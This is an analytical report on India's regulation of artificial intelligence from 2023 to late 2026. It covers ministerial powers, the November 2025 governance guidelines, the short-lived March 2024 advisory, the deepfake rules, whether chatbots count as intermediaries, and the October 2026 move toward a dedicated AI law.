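# India's October 2026 move toward a dedicated artificial intelligence law

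## Who makes AI policy in India and what law already applies

In October 2026 India's government said that the risks of artificial intelligence now call for a law. On 8 October Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and information technology, promised a consultation paper within a month (Hindustan Times, *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month*, 2026), and on 23 October he said that the risks had crossed a threshold (Hindustan Times, *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law*, 2026). EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) notes that the government had changed its position since December 2025, when it held that India did not need a law covering every sector at that stage. By 6 December 2026 the ministry had not published the paper, and it cited developments in advanced AI models (Hindustan Times, *MeitY cites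 developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed*, 2026).

### Ministers, officials and advisers

India has no single authority for AI, according to the law firm CMS's guide *AI laws and regulation in India*. The lead ministry is the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which handles information technology policy and the country's cyber laws. How much MeitY can decide alone depends on two sets of rules that the president issued in January 1961 under article 77 of the Constitution. The Cabinet Secretariat's *Government of India (Allocation of Business) Rules, 1961* distribute subjects among the ministries and let the president, on the prime minister's advice, put each ministry in a minister's charge. The Secretariat's *Government of India (Transaction of Business) Rules, 1961* govern how a minister makes decisions.

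Rule 3 of the Transaction of Business Rules lets the minister in charge, or officials acting under the minister's directions, decide a ministry's business. Vaishnaw can therefore order a consultation paper, issue guidelines and approve rules under the Acts that MeitY administers, but he cannot commit the government to a bill. Every ministry whose business a decision is likely to affect must agree to it, and if one refuses, the matter goes to the Cabinet. AI policy triggers this requirement more often than most subjects because banking, medical devices, policing and copyright all belong to other ministries. MeitY must also consult the Law Ministry on any proposal for legislation, and the full Cabinet, not one of its standing committees, must decide every case involving legislation. Setting up a new regulator as an autonomous body would also need the Cabinet's approval.

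The list of cases reserved for the Cabinet has no separate entry for rules made under an existing Act. MeitY has to consult the Law Ministry on those rules too, but a minister can ordinarily approve them without a Cabinet decision. That is probably part of why India set its first binding duties on AI content through the deepfake rules of February 2026 rather than through a statute.

S. Krishnan, the secretary of MeitY, is its senior civil servant. Under rule 11 he heads its administration and is responsible for the proper conduct of its business. When reporters asked him in July 2026 for a date for an AI law, he described the limits of his post. The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026) quotes him as saying that officials can "prepare draft legislation", but he would not say when a law might come out. His statements are therefore good evidence of what the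 ministry is working on, but not of when, or whether, a bill will reach Parliament.

Ajay Kumar Sood, the Principal Scientific Adviser (PSA), can advise on AI policy but cannot make rules or introduce a bill. His office advises the prime minister and the cabinet on science and technology, according to its *About Office of PSA*. The government created the office in November 1999 and placed it under the Cabinet Secretariat in August 2018. The Secretariat comes under the prime minister, so Sood works in a different part of government from Vaishnaw. He also chairs the prime minister's advisory council on science, technology and innovation, according to the India Science and Technology portal. If Sood argues for regulation in public, he may well be giving the prime minister the same advice in private, but MeitY does not have to draft what he recommends.

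Because so many ministries have a stake in AI policy, the government set up the AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) in April 2026 to coordinate them. The group brings ministries together at a high level and draws on a committee of technology and policy experts, according to Nadkarni's column for the privacy association IAPP, *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*.

### What guidelines, rules, consultation papers and statutes can compel

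The AI Governance Guidelines that MeitY released in November 2025 set out principles and recommend voluntary measures, so a company can ignore them without breaking the law. They may still matter, because a ministry can later make a recommendation binding. For example, MeitY first used advisories, which are letters of instruction to online platforms, to ask for labels and identifiers on AI-generated content. According to CMS, these became binding requirements on 20 February 2026, when the amended rules took effect.

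The government can make binding rules only under a power that an Act of Parliament gives it, and each set of rules begins by naming that power. The 2011 rules for online platforms, the Ministry of Communications and Information Technology's *The Information Technology (Intermediaries guidelines) Rules, 2011*, cite sections 79 and 87 of the Information Technology Act, 2000 (the IT Act), India's main law on computers and online services. Despite the word "guidelines" in their titles, these rules and the 2021 rules that replaced them are legally binding. Section 79 concerns intermediaries, meaning services that handle other people's content, so rules under it cannot place duties on a company that is not an intermediary, however risky its product. A court can strike down a rule that goes further than its Act allows.

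A consultation paper asks the public for views on questions or options. It is not a draft bill, and it binds neither companies nor the government that issues it. A comparable document, the commerce ministry's December 2025 working paper on generative AI and copyright, proposed giving AI developers a blanket licence to train on copyrighted works and requiring them to pay royalties once they commercialise the result. It did not change the Copyright Act. Even a draft law can stall. The proposed Digital India Act, meant to replace the IT Act, has been in draft since 2023, according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026*, a practice guide with an India chapter by the Mumbai firm ANA Law Group.

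Only an Act of Parliament can impose duties on a class of companies that no existing law covers. It can also create offences, set penalties, establish a regulator and give the government power to make further rules. These powers are the practical difference between India's approach until 2026 and the one its ministers now propose.

### Data protection, consumer, criminal and financial law

India has no AI statute, but most of its existing laws apply regardless of the technology used. The law against fraud, for example, also covers fraud committed with a cloned voice.

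The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 (DPDP Act) applies wherever an AI system handles personal data, in training or in use. It requires an organisation that decides how to use such data, a "data fiduciary", to obtain informed consent, keep the data secure and report breaches. According to Chambers, the fiduciary must report a breach without delay and send an updated report within 72 hours. The government may designate organisations that use the most data, or the most sensitive data, as "significant" data fiduciaries, which must also carry out impact assessments and audits that extend to their algorithms. A Data Protection Board can impose fines.

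Much of the Act is not yet in force. Parliament passed it in 2023, but the timetable the government notified in November 2025 phases it in. The provisions on the Board came first. Those on consent managers (services through which people give and withdraw consent) were to follow after a year, and the main duties on companies after eighteen months, in May 2027. In August 2026 Nadkarni still described the sections on children's data as moving toward implementation. The main duties are due to take effect almost four years after the Act was passed, so a new AI law may also be slow to address the present risks that ministers cite.

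The Central Consumer Protection Authority enforces the Consumer Protection Act, 2019, which covers unfair trade practices, including "dark patterns", interface designs that push people into choices they did not intend. According to Chambers, developers may also be liable under the Act, or for negligence, when an AI system malfunctions or produces unsafe output. Criminal liability comes from the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, 2023, the general criminal code, and from the IT Act, whose offences include identity theft, cheating by impersonation and publishing obscene material. These laws were not written for autonomous systems. They assign liability to a person who acted or failed to act, and that person is harder to identify when software has acted with little human supervision.

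Industry regulators have gone further in addressing AI, though mostly through advice. In 2025, a committee of the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, produced a framework with seven principles and 26 recommendations for banks and other financial firms. The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), which oversees the stock markets, proposed a five-point framework in a consultation paper for the use of AI and machine learning by exchanges, depositories and the other firms it supervises. The Competition Commission has recommended that companies audit their own AI systems for breaches of competition law. The drug regulator oversees medical devices that use AI, and the national response team, CERT-In, handles cybersecurity incidents.

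These bodies know their industries and already hold licensing or supervisory powers, so their advice carries more weight than its legal form suggests. A bank, for example, is unlikely to ignore advice from the central bank. But their authority is limited to their own industries, so a lender's credit-scoring model is supervised, while the company that built the general-purpose model underneath it may not be. In May 2026, Chambers found that India had not yet seen significant AI-specific enforcement.

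In practice, much of India's regulation of AI has come from the courts. In 2024 the Bombay High Court held that cloning the singer Arijit Singh's voice for commercial use violated his personality rights. On 5 August 2026 the same court ordered platforms to take down deepfakes that falsely tied the minister Nitin Gadkari and his family to alleged impropriety over an ethanol programme, and it asked why people had to go to court to get plainly abusive material removed. On 24 July 2026 the Delhi High Court refused the news agency ANI interim relief against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. It found at that preliminary stage that the fair-dealing exception in copyright law covered OpenAI's storage of ANI's reports for training. Nadkarni recounts both 2026 orders. Courts can rule only on the disputes brought to them, usually after the harm has happened, and they help those who can afford to sue.

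### Whether a chatbot is an intermediary

The IT Act matters most for chatbots and deepfakes, and it is also where the present law is least settled. Its current definition of an intermediary comes from a 2008 amending Act (India Code, 2008). An intermediary for an electronic record is anyone who "on behalf of another person receives, stores or transmits that record" or provides a service relating to it. The definition lists telecom companies, web hosts, search engines, online marketplaces and cyber cafes, but not systems that generate text.

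Under section 79, as reproduced in UNODC's *Base de données sur la législation*, a United Nations collection of laws, an intermediary can claim safe harbour, which means it is not liable for third-party information that it hosts or makes available. To qualify, it must either limit its function to giving access to a system that carries other people's information, or refrain from initiating the transmission, selecting who receives it, or selecting or modifying its contents. In either case, it must also observe due diligence and follow the government's rules. A social network that fails to do so loses its immunity rather than automatically being fined, and prosecutors or private claimants can then pursue it under other laws for what its users posted. CMS therefore describes MeitY's enforcement against AI-generated content as indirect.

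The Internet Democracy Project's *Section 79 and the IT Rules* calls the rules a worrying step toward privatised censorship, because private companies decide what may stay online. Platforms have a reason to remove too much, since they risk liability for leaving a post up and little for taking it down.

Chatbots fit this scheme badly because the user supplies a prompt but the system composes the reply, which makes it hard to say whose information the reply is. During the Monsoon Session of 2026 (20 July to 13 August), Manish Tewari, the member of Parliament for Chandigarh, asked the government whether generative AI tools and chatbots count as intermediaries. He also asked whether it would write separate rules to distinguish platforms that host other people's material from those that create their own.

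Jitin Prasada, the minister of state (a junior minister) at MeitY, replied in writing on 29 July. He said the IT Act is technology-neutral, and Outlook India quoted him as saying that a system's status "depends upon the nature of the service provided, the functions performed" and the provisions that apply. This is a defensible statement of the law. One company may run both a search tool that passes on links and an assistant that writes essays, and the two could have different statuses under the Act. But Tewari had asked about chatbots, and Prasada did not say what status a chatbot has.

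The Calcutta High Court had already come closer to an answer when the online marketplace IndiaMart complained of losing web traffic because of ChatGPT. The court saw this as purely economic loss and found that businesses have no legal right to be promoted on someone else's platform. According to the law firm JSA (2026), it also contrasted ChatGPT with traditional search engines and considered it likely to be an "originator". The IT Act uses that term for whoever generates or sends an electronic message, excluding intermediaries. The finding is tentative and comes from one High Court, so it does not settle the question for the country.

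If other courts adopted it, OpenAI would lose safe harbour and answer for ChatGPT's output as its own. But the February 2026 rules, which require labels and technical safeguards from services that let users generate realistic synthetic media, bind only intermediaries. A company whose generator counted as an originator could therefore argue that those duties no longer applied to it. The government evidently assumed when it wrote the rules that at least some generative tools are intermediaries, and Prasada's reply does not resolve the conflict. The government did not promise the separate rules that Tewari requested. It said that it was still consulting on policy, legal and institutional questions, and that any new law would go through the usual legislative process.

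## Guidelines instead of a statute, 2023 to December 2025

Prasada's noncommittal reply to Tewari in July 2026 was already a change of tone. In April 2023 and again in December 2025, ministers told Parliament that the government was not bringing in a general law on AI. The policy wavered between those dates. MeitY proposed a statute that would have covered high-risk AI, and for two weeks in March 2024 it demanded that companies ask permission before releasing untested models.

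### Refusal, proposal and the advisory of March 2024

On 5 April 2023 Vaishnaw told the Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament, that the government was "not considering bringing a law or regulating the growth of artificial intelligence". He was answering Shyam Singh Yadav, a member of the house. A few days earlier Sridhar Vembu, the head of the software company Zoho, had written to the government asking for immediate regulation, according to Inc42's *Despite Concerns And Risks, No Plans To Regulate AI*. Vaishnaw acknowledged ethical concerns and pointed to papers on responsible AI by NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, according to Deccan Herald's *Govt not considering to regulate AI growth*. He put no time limit or condition on the refusal, though the government later did.

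MeitY was meanwhile preparing a statute that would have regulated AI. Its blueprint for a Digital India Act, published at around the same time, referred to the "regulation of high-risk AI systems", according to Mohanty and Sahu's *India's Advance on AI Regulation* (2024), a study for the think tank Carnegie India. Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025) describes a presentation that MeitY showed at meetings with interested groups that year. It outlined a legal and institutional framework for testing the quality of high-risk systems, covering subjects including algorithmic accountability, security vulnerabilities, AI-based targeting of advertisements and content moderation.

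In June 2023, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then minister of state at MeitY, said the government would regulate AI, like any other technology, "through the prism of user harm" (Udayavani, *Govt will regulate AI, other tech from perspective of harm*, 2023). That August, Udayavani's *Why India can afford to wait and watch before regulating AI* (2023) called this a U-turn. The two ministers may have disagreed less than that suggests, because a government can decline to regulate the growth of a technology and still penalise the harm it does. Even so, a statutory testing regime for high-risk systems is regulation of AI in any ordinary sense, and companies could not have told from the two statements which policy they faced.

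The proposal went no further. Chambers found in 2025 that MeitY had still not circulated a draft, and Singh (2025) reported no progress that December in *India not planning separate AI law; Digital India Act remains stalled*. Mohanty and Sahu add that the ministry had a practical reason to consider other options, because amending the IT Act would take less time than replacing it.

On 1 March 2024, with a general election approaching, MeitY issued an advisory telling intermediaries and platforms to obtain the government's "explicit permission" before offering "under-tested" or "unreliable" AI models to Indian users. They also had to label such systems as fallible, warn users through a consent pop-up and embed metadata in AI-generated content to make it traceable. The Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's new AI advisory* (2024) links the move to an answer that Google's chatbot Gemini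 had given a journalist about the prime minister. The ministry wanted companies to comply at once and report what they had done.

The legal basis was weak. IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI* explains that advisories are not binding rules in Indian law. It is also hard to see which Act would have given MeitY the power to license AI models. Companies still had reason to take the letter seriously, because the ministry tied it to the due diligence that intermediaries must observe to keep their safe harbour. A platform that ignored it might have to defend its immunity in a later case over a user's post. It was also unclear who had to apply, since every large language model is unreliable to some degree.

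Start-up founders objected loudly. Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, called the advisory a "bad move by India" (IPRMENTLAW, 2024). MeitY replaced it on 15 March. In *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024), the law firm AZB & Partners presumes that industry concerns were the cause. The new version dropped the permission requirement and the compliance report, according to Inc42's *IT ministry removes approval need for new AI models rollout* (2024), but like the original, it took effect immediately and rested on the same due diligence duties.

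Nachiappan (2024), in *India's Nimble AI Approach*, takes the reversal as a sign of agility. That seems generous, given that companies had to comply immediately with a demand that lasted fourteen days. Mohanty and Sahu's interviews suggest a less flattering explanation, that officials disagreed about how far to regulate AI. One official told them that the first advisory owed more to another agency's influence than to MeitY, which favoured light regulation. Others in government wanted more intervention. A member of the prime minister's economic advisory council had published a report calling for "proactive regulatory intervention", and another official involved in AI policy complained that MeitY was "not doing enough" about the risks. The account of the advisory's origin rests on one anonymous official, who had an interest in clearing the ministry of blame, but it is consistent with these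 disagreements.

### The report of January 2025

By the end of 2024 the government had stopped telling Parliament outright that it would not bring in an AI law. On 6 December Rajeev Shukla, a member of the Rajya Sabha, the upper house, asked whether it was planning a law to regulate the use of AI and, if not, why not. Vaishnaw answered all five parts of the question in a single statement that did not say whether a law was planned. In MeitY's *Laws for Regulation of Use of AI* (2024), the official text of the exchange, he named hallucination, bias, misinformation and deepfakes as challenges and accepted that AI needed "guardrails". For guardrails, he cited the 2021 rules for online platforms, the DPDP Act and an advisory group under the Principal Scientific Adviser, which was working on a regulatory framework specific to India.

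Few people outside government were pressing for a general statute at that point. Mohanty and Sahu interviewed seventeen officials, executives, lawyers, technologists and scholars, and also drew on other discussions. None of the industry representatives they spoke to supported a standalone AI law, and most of the civil society representatives thought India should not adopt a comprehensive one yet. Lawyers were divided. Participants disagreed over whether the risks were new, how far existing law reached and whether companies could regulate themselves. The sample is too small, and the interviewees anonymous, to establish a national consensus, but the interviews show that many specialists already held the position the Guidelines later took.

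The advisory group had given the drafting to a subcommittee, which MeitY formed on 9 November 2023, and the ministry published the draft for comment on 6 January 2025. The subcommittee held that regulation should aim to minimise harm, according to Storyboard18's *Govt panel report on AI Governance Guidelines* (2025). Adgully's *India proposes comprehensive AI governance framework* reports that the subcommittee also accepted that regulation has costs and that the government should regulate only where specific and significant risks make it necessary. It proposed a coordination committee of ministries and a technical secretariat, which would develop measures of accountability and build a database of AI incidents. It also wanted to use technology for part of the enforcement, an idea that became the techno-legal approach.

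MeitY first gave the public until 27 January to respond, then extended the deadline to 27 February, according to the government portal IndiaAI. It received more than 2,500 submissions. The Centre for Internet & Society, a research organisation, called the report a welcome step, but several other responses raised the objections that critics would later make to the final text.

One of these came from the Internet Governance Project's *India's report on AI governance guidelines development* (2025). The project, a research group on internet policy, thought the subcommittee was wrong to treat AI as one subject. It thought software that diagnoses disease should go through the same kind of review as drugs, and software that navigates aircraft should meet aviation standards. A regulator cannot judge how much damage a product can cause just from knowing that it is AI. The project therefore rejected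 both a general AI law and general self-regulation. It also expected developers and their customers to settle much of the liability by contract. That may work between two companies, but a person wrongly refused a loan by a bank's software has no contract with its developer.

Pandey, a professor at the National Law Institute University in Bhopal, and his students took the opposite view. In *Submission of Comments from Public on the Report on AI Governance Guidelines*, Pandey, Sethi and Hussain (2025) asked the subcommittee to name the legislation it wanted instead of observing that compliance needed upgrading. They pointed out that the report called for regular monitoring of AI systems but did not say who should do it or what should happen when the monitor found a problem. They also noted that the report did not address whether India needed a deepfake law, although deepfakes had peaked during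 the elections, or say whether responsibility should fall only on developers and deployers or also on "integrators", the firms that fit one company's model into another's product.

### What the Guidelines recommend

MeitY released the final Guidelines on 5 November 2025, the date on the Press Information Bureau's official announcement, *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines under IndiaAI Mission* (2025). Sood unveiled them in Krishnan's presence. Some news reports date the release to 2026, perhaps because the Press Information Bureau issued an explainer about the Guidelines that February. LexisNexis' *India's new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach* (2025) calls the final text a "significantly changed revision" of the January draft.

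A new committee wrote MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025). MeitY appointed the members in July 2025 under Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology in Madras who had also served on the subcommittee. They included officials from MeitY and the telecommunications department, a partner in a law firm, a researcher at Microsoft and a co-founder of iSPIRT, a think tank for the software industry. No member represented a consumer or civil-liberties organisation. Amlan Mohanty, who co-wrote the Carnegie study, was also a member, and the guidelines clearly show his influence. They include all five of the study's categories of risk and add national security as a sixth, and their annex matching harms to existing laws follows a table in the study almost row for row.

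The committee adapted its seven principles, or "sutras", from a Reserve Bank report of August 2025 for use in every sector. It put trust first because, it reasoned, people will not adopt AI at scale without it. People First means that humans should keep final control of AI systems as far as possible. Fairness and Equity calls for testing for bias, particularly against marginalised communities. Accountability assigns responsibility by function, risk of harm and due diligence. Understandable by Design means that systems should have explanations that users and regulators can follow, as far as the technology allows. Safety, Resilience and Sustainability covers robustness and early warning, and also favours small models that use fewer resources.

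The other principle, Innovation over Restraint, is a weaker position against regulation than its name suggests. The committee wrote that responsible innovation should come before caution "all other things being equal". Taken literally, this favours innovation only when the options are otherwise equal. It doesn't settle how to treat a system that poses a serious risk, because other things are then not equal.

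The recommendations fall into six areas: infrastructure, capacity building, policy and regulation, risk mitigation, accountability, and institutions. The first two have little to do with restricting AI. Under infrastructure, MeitY's committee counted more than 38,000 graphics processors (the chips that train and run AI models) that the government was making available at subsidised rates, and it proposed tax rebates and cheap loans to help small firms adopt AI. Capacity building means training officials, police and the public. The committee understood governance to include promoting the technology, which helps explain why it did not turn first to a law.

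The guidelines proposed an AI Governance Group, a small permanent body under the Principal Scientific Adviser that would bring together ministries, regulators and advisers. A Technology and Policy Expert Committee would brief the group, and the existing AI Safety Institute would test systems, assess risks and draft standards. None of these bodies could fine a company, and enforcement would stay with each sector's regulators. The government did not set up AIGEG, its coordinating group, until April 2026.

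Most of the risk mitigation is voluntary. The committee had in mind companies' own principles, technical standards, collective pledges and audits, with stricter requirements for riskier systems. A low-risk application might need only a transparency report and a channel for complaints, while a system used in health or finance might need additional safeguards. To persuade companies to take part, the committee suggested access to regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials with some legal immunity), public certification, technical help and venture capital. It also proposed a national database of AI incidents, to which organisations could report their own failures without fear of penalties. This makes sense as a way to learn about accidents, since a firm that expects a fine will not report them, but it does not help the people harmed.

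The committee also worried about systems that escape human control. It recommended human review at critical decision points, and circuit breakers and automatic checks where machines act too fast for human review, as in high-speed trading. It also wanted audit trails and regular testing in critical sectors. These precautions are sensible, but the document is non-binding, so they depend on operators being willing to pay for them.

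The committee was more cautious on liability. It favoured a graded system in which a company's responsibility depends on its role in the chain from developer to user, how much risk it could foresee and how much care it took. It noted the Reserve Bank committee's call for tolerance towards a first or isolated failure, but did not quite adopt it. It did not say how a developer and a deployer should split the damages when their product causes a loss, and it left the detailed rules for later.

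Although the committee was generally confident in existing law, it identified several gaps. It found that the IT Act needs amendment to clarify how the law classifies AI systems, what duties apply to them and how liability arises. Safe harbour under section 79 did not seem to cover many systems that generate or modify content. The committee asked for a review of the Act against prenatal sex determination, because a model that analyses medical scans could reveal the sex of a foetus. It listed open questions about how far the DPDP Act lets developers train on public personal data, and it supported a copyright exception for text and data mining, with protection for rights holders. It called deepfakes a "growing menace to society" and asked for immediate action, starting with an expert committee on standards for authenticating content.

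### The conditions attached to "no separate law"

MeitY argued against a statute in only a few lines of its text. It said that existing laws on information technology, data protection, consumer protection and crime can govern the uses of AI, so a separate law is not needed "at this stage", "given the current assessment of risks". The committee had been a little more careful in its chapter on regulation, where it wrote that existing law can address "many of the risks", and it never claimed that existing law can address all of them.

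Each of these qualifications meant the conclusion could change later without anyone having to admit a mistake. "At this stage" limits it to the present, and the reference to the current assessment makes it depend on facts that may change. The conclusion also had to be provisional because India had little evidence to base it on. The same committee recommended a risk framework and an incident database because the country needed data on the harm AI was causing, and a year earlier Mohanty and Sahu had found no credible, evidence-based classification of AI risks for India.

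After declining a new law, the committee added that regulators must enforce existing laws in a timely and consistent way. If they did not, the case for relying on them would weaken, regardless of how the technology developed.

The committee then described several routes to binding law. Parliament could amend the copyright and information technology statutes. If existing regulation could not deal with emerging risks to individuals, the government might introduce additional rights or obligations, such as a right to move one's data between services. As the industry matured, regulators could turn some voluntary measures into mandatory baseline requirements. The action plan puts these steps in order:

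| Stage | Changes to the law | Other measures |
|---|---|---|
| Short term | Analyse gaps, suggest amendments and rules, develop liability regimes | Set up the new bodies, adopt voluntary commitments, develop a risk framework |
| Medium term | Amend laws as needed | Publish common standards, run the incident database, pilot sandboxes |
| Long term | Adopt new laws for emerging risks and capabilities | Review the framework, plan for future scenarios |

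The committee's plan includes new laws in the last of its three stages. The committee gave no dates for the stages, so the text alone doesn't show whether a statute in 2026 or 2027 would be early. It suggested that MeitY might publish a schedule for compliance with the accountability measures within nine to twelve months, which would have fallen between August and November 2026. It also accepted that "binding legal enforcement may be necessary" after the voluntary phase.

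Krishnan said in the official announcement of the Guidelines that the focus remained on "using existing legislation wherever possible". He also promised that the government "will not be found wanting" if the need for legislation arose, according to a news report reproduced on Nilesh Singit's website.

### The statements of December 2025

A month later the ministry was still firmly inclined against legislating. On 16 December Krishnan told Assocham, a business association likely to welcome the message, that the government would avoid new AI laws or regulations unless they were "absolutely necessary", according to The Week's *Govt prefers existing laws over new regulations to govern AI* (2025). Rediff's *AI Regulation*, which gives a fuller version of his remarks, reports that he said India already had many laws and that he was inclined to see what they could do before adding another.

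Prasada gave Parliament the formal position on 19 December in a statement to the Rajya Sabha, officially released as Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (2025). He described India's approach as balanced and pragmatic, combining legal safeguards with technological solutions, and said that the government was funding research on tools for detecting deepfakes, protecting privacy and improving cybersecurity. The Guidelines relied on existing laws, including the IT Act, the DPDP Act and the regulations of each sector. They introduced no new statutory mechanisms "such as independent audits, appeals, or new oversight bodies", and described a new horizontal AI law, covering all sectors, as "not required at this stage".

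Prasada kept the time limit but left out the reference to the current assessment of risks, so his summary sounds a little more settled than the original text. The word "horizontal" rules out a single law for the whole economy but leaves room for amendments and for a narrower statute on, say, deepfakes or the most capable models.

The claim in the release's title is harder to defend. The Guidelines have no legal force, so they cannot prohibit anyone from deploying a system, and the committee's text recommends more safeguards for high-risk systems, not a ban. If an existing law or sector regulator prohibits a particular use, that prohibition would have applied without the Guidelines. Prasada's own list of the mechanisms the Guidelines do not create makes the title look like an overstatement.

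### Three premises of the case for guidelines

The most influential argument for guidelines was that existing law was sufficient, and it has considerable merit. Most Indian laws apply regardless of technology, so the rules on misleading advertisements also cover advertisements for AI products. In its comments on the January report, the Internet Governance Project made the same point about discrimination, saying that a victim can challenge an AI system that discriminates where Indian law already forbids it. A new statute that repeated these prohibitions would add little and would create disputes about which law applies.

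Existing law is harder to apply when AI changes what a victim can know or prove. One expert whom Mohanty and Sahu interviewed gave the example of a hospital that collects health data for a diagnosis, then uses it to train a model without telling the patient. Data protection law requires consent, but a patient who never hears of the second use cannot refuse it. Mohanty and Sahu therefore suggested that India consider two new rights that stricter enforcement of existing law would not provide: a right to object to automated decisions and a right to compensation for misuse of AI.

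When the committee relied on the DPDP Act in early November 2025, the government had not yet notified the Act's rules. It notified the Act and the rules on 13 November, eight days after releasing the Guidelines, according to Prasada's reply in the Lok Sabha (MeitY). For personal data, at least, the main duties under "existing law" would not bind companies until May 2027.

The worry that early rules would slow innovation had the most support from industry. Many of the experts in Mohanty and Sahu's study thought binding rules were premature because India had no comprehensive risk assessment and no evidence of a market failure that would justify the compliance costs. Indian firms mostly build applications on models made by others, and a start-up founder warned that heavy duties on deployers would hurt India in the area where it was strongest. The government had expected AI to add nearly 500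 billion dollars to national output by 2025. One scholar, however, called the conflict between regulation and innovation a "convenient oversimplification" that benefits established companies.

None of this measures how much a given rule would reduce innovation, and the forecast of economic gains did not estimate what India would lose by regulating. The lack of evidence of harm is also a weaker argument than it looks, since nobody was collecting that evidence systematically. The March 2024 advisory, which opponents of regulation could cite, alarmed the industry because it made a vague licensing demand without warning. A bill that went through consultation and parliamentary debate, and set out companies' obligations in advance, might cause much less disruption than further advisories of that kind.

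The pace of the technology was another reason for caution about a statute. The August 2023 Udayavani article warned against rushing into a comprehensive law that might soon be out of date. MeitY's committee wrote that AI agents, systems that act on their own with little supervision, might require India to rethink how it governs AI. The IT Act of 2000 illustrates the risk, since lawyers are still trying to fit chatbots into its definition of an intermediary.

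That example can also support the opposite conclusion. The Act has lasted because it leaves the detail to rules, which the government can change without returning to Parliament. MeitY amended the 2021 rules in 2022 and 2023. A statute that fixes technical definitions ages badly. An AI law that set out general duties, named a regulator and left thresholds to rules would be less exposed to this objection. However, it would give the executive wide discretion, and the advisory of March 2024 gives some reason for concern about that.

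The argument from speed therefore counts more against a detailed law than against any law at all. The committee hoped that voluntary standards would generate evidence for later binding rules, and legislators should write a better statute if they can see which safeguards companies have tried and which worked. But this depends on companies adopting the standards and publishing the results, which the committee could only encourage.

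### Enforcement and remedies

In 2025, critics complained most often that nobody could enforce such a framework, and much of this criticism came in response to the January draft. The Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital-rights group, wanted any framework for AI to include constitutional values and enforceable legal standards. IFF (2025) argued that self-regulation and broad ethical principles were a helpful start but not enough to guarantee the rights and welfare of Indians. Some of the executives and experts in Mohanty and Sahu's study were also sceptical. One expert objected that the people who stand to profit from a technology should not decide its social effects. Another thought that self-regulation does little to separate good actors from bad ones. This is a serious problem for a voluntary scheme, because the companies most likely to cause harm are the least likely to sign up.

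MeitY's committee conceded that voluntary frameworks lack legal enforceability, so it looked for other kinds of pressure: published test results, certificates from auditors, violations reported by competitors and civil society, and hearings at which regulators or parliamentary committees could question firms. Some of these can work on a large company that sells to banks or government departments, but they will have much less effect on an anonymous developer of a deepfake app. The government also argued that the criminal law and the sector regulators remain in place, so the Guidelines leave nobody free to break the law. That is true, but it leaves open whether existing law covers the harm.

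Nasscom, the trade body for India's technology companies, praised the direction as pragmatic and said that the wording on a separate law was a "near-verbatim reflection" of its own position, according to Lokmat Times. The resemblance suggests that the committee found Nasscom's submissions persuasive, though it does not make the position wrong. A critic who wanted enforceable duties could reasonably feel that the consultation had favored the other side.

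The Guidelines recommend that every organisation deploying AI give people harmed by it a visible complaints channel that works in several languages and responds within a reasonable time. Their list of recommendations also proposes to "mandate" such channels and to "impose obligations" on developers and deployers in proportion to their function and the risk. Only binding law can do either, and the Guidelines are not binding. The committee was in effect asking for legislation, or at least for rules under an Act that permits them, in a document that advised against a separate statute.

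Until someone makes those rules, a person has no appeal under the Guidelines if a company rejects their complaint, as Prasada's statement of 19 December confirmed. The complainant can still go to a consumer forum, a regulator or a court under existing law, but must first establish which company in the chain is responsible. The committee had listed clear liability regimes among its short-term tasks. Much of that liability depends on how the law classifies chatbots, and when Tewari asked about this in July 2026, the government still had no definite answer.

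## Legal duties built into software and the first binding AI rules, December 2025 to February 2026

While ministers told Parliament that India did not need a general AI law, the government developed two alternatives. The Principal Scientific Adviser's office wanted developers to build legal requirements into AI systems, so that software would enforce part of the law. MeitY used its existing powers under the IT Act to regulate deepfakes. By the end of February 2026, the adviser's office had published a white paper with no legal force, and MeitY had made binding rules that covered online platforms but left out many AI developers.

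### The techno-legal approach

The government had been using the term "techno-legal" for about a year. The Internet Governance Project (2025) noted that the subcommittee draft MeitY published in January 2025 recommended a techno-legal approach in place of "command-and-control" regulation. Under command and control, the state sets rules and punishes those who break them. Sood listed the techno-legal approach among India's priorities at a meeting in Paris on 10 February 2025, according to the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser's *Second India-France AI Policy Roundtable* (2025). Prasada also described India's AI regulation as techno-legal in the December 2025 statement to the Rajya Sabha, according to the Press Information Bureau release.

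On 22 December, three days after that statement, Sood chaired a roundtable on the idea. Bhat reports in *High-Level Roundtable on Techno-Legal AI Regulation* that Sood's office organised it with the iSPIRT Foundation and the Centre for Responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology in Madras. Both partners were sympathetic to the idea. Ravindran, who moderated part of the discussion, had chaired the committee that wrote the Guidelines, and an iSPIRT co-founder had been a member. iSPIRT also promotes the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA), a system for sharing data with consent that would be used more widely under a techno-legal policy.

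Sood said India was ready to adopt the approach, according to the Free Press Journal's *'India Ready To Adopt Techno-Legal Approach To AI Governance'* (2025). The participants also discussed how data might leak from AI systems and how far privacy protection slows those systems down or makes them less accurate, New Kerala reports.

Sood's office released its white paper, *Strengthening AI Governance Through Techno-Legal Framework*, on 23 January 2026, according to IANS's *Centre releases white paper on strengthening AI governance*. The paper proposed making governance "an intrinsic feature of any AI system" (quoted in IAPP, 2026), and Sood called the approach pro-innovation in his foreword. The office preferred technical controls backed by existing law and did not propose a separate AI law, as Bansal (2026) explains in *Why India’s Latest AI Governance White Paper Rejects a Standalone AI Law*.

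The office, however, was much less confident in existing law than ministers had been. According to DT Next's *Flagging governance risks*, the office found that the IT Act and the DPDP Act offer only limited safeguards and that Parliament had not designed them for the risks that arise across an AI system's life. Prosecutors usually invoke the provisions on impersonation, obscenity and defamation after the harm has happened. By then a developer may have sold a biased model to hospitals, banks and welfare departments, and correcting it is extremely difficult. These findings weaken the argument that existing law is enough and support earlier intervention, though that could come through a statute as well as through software.

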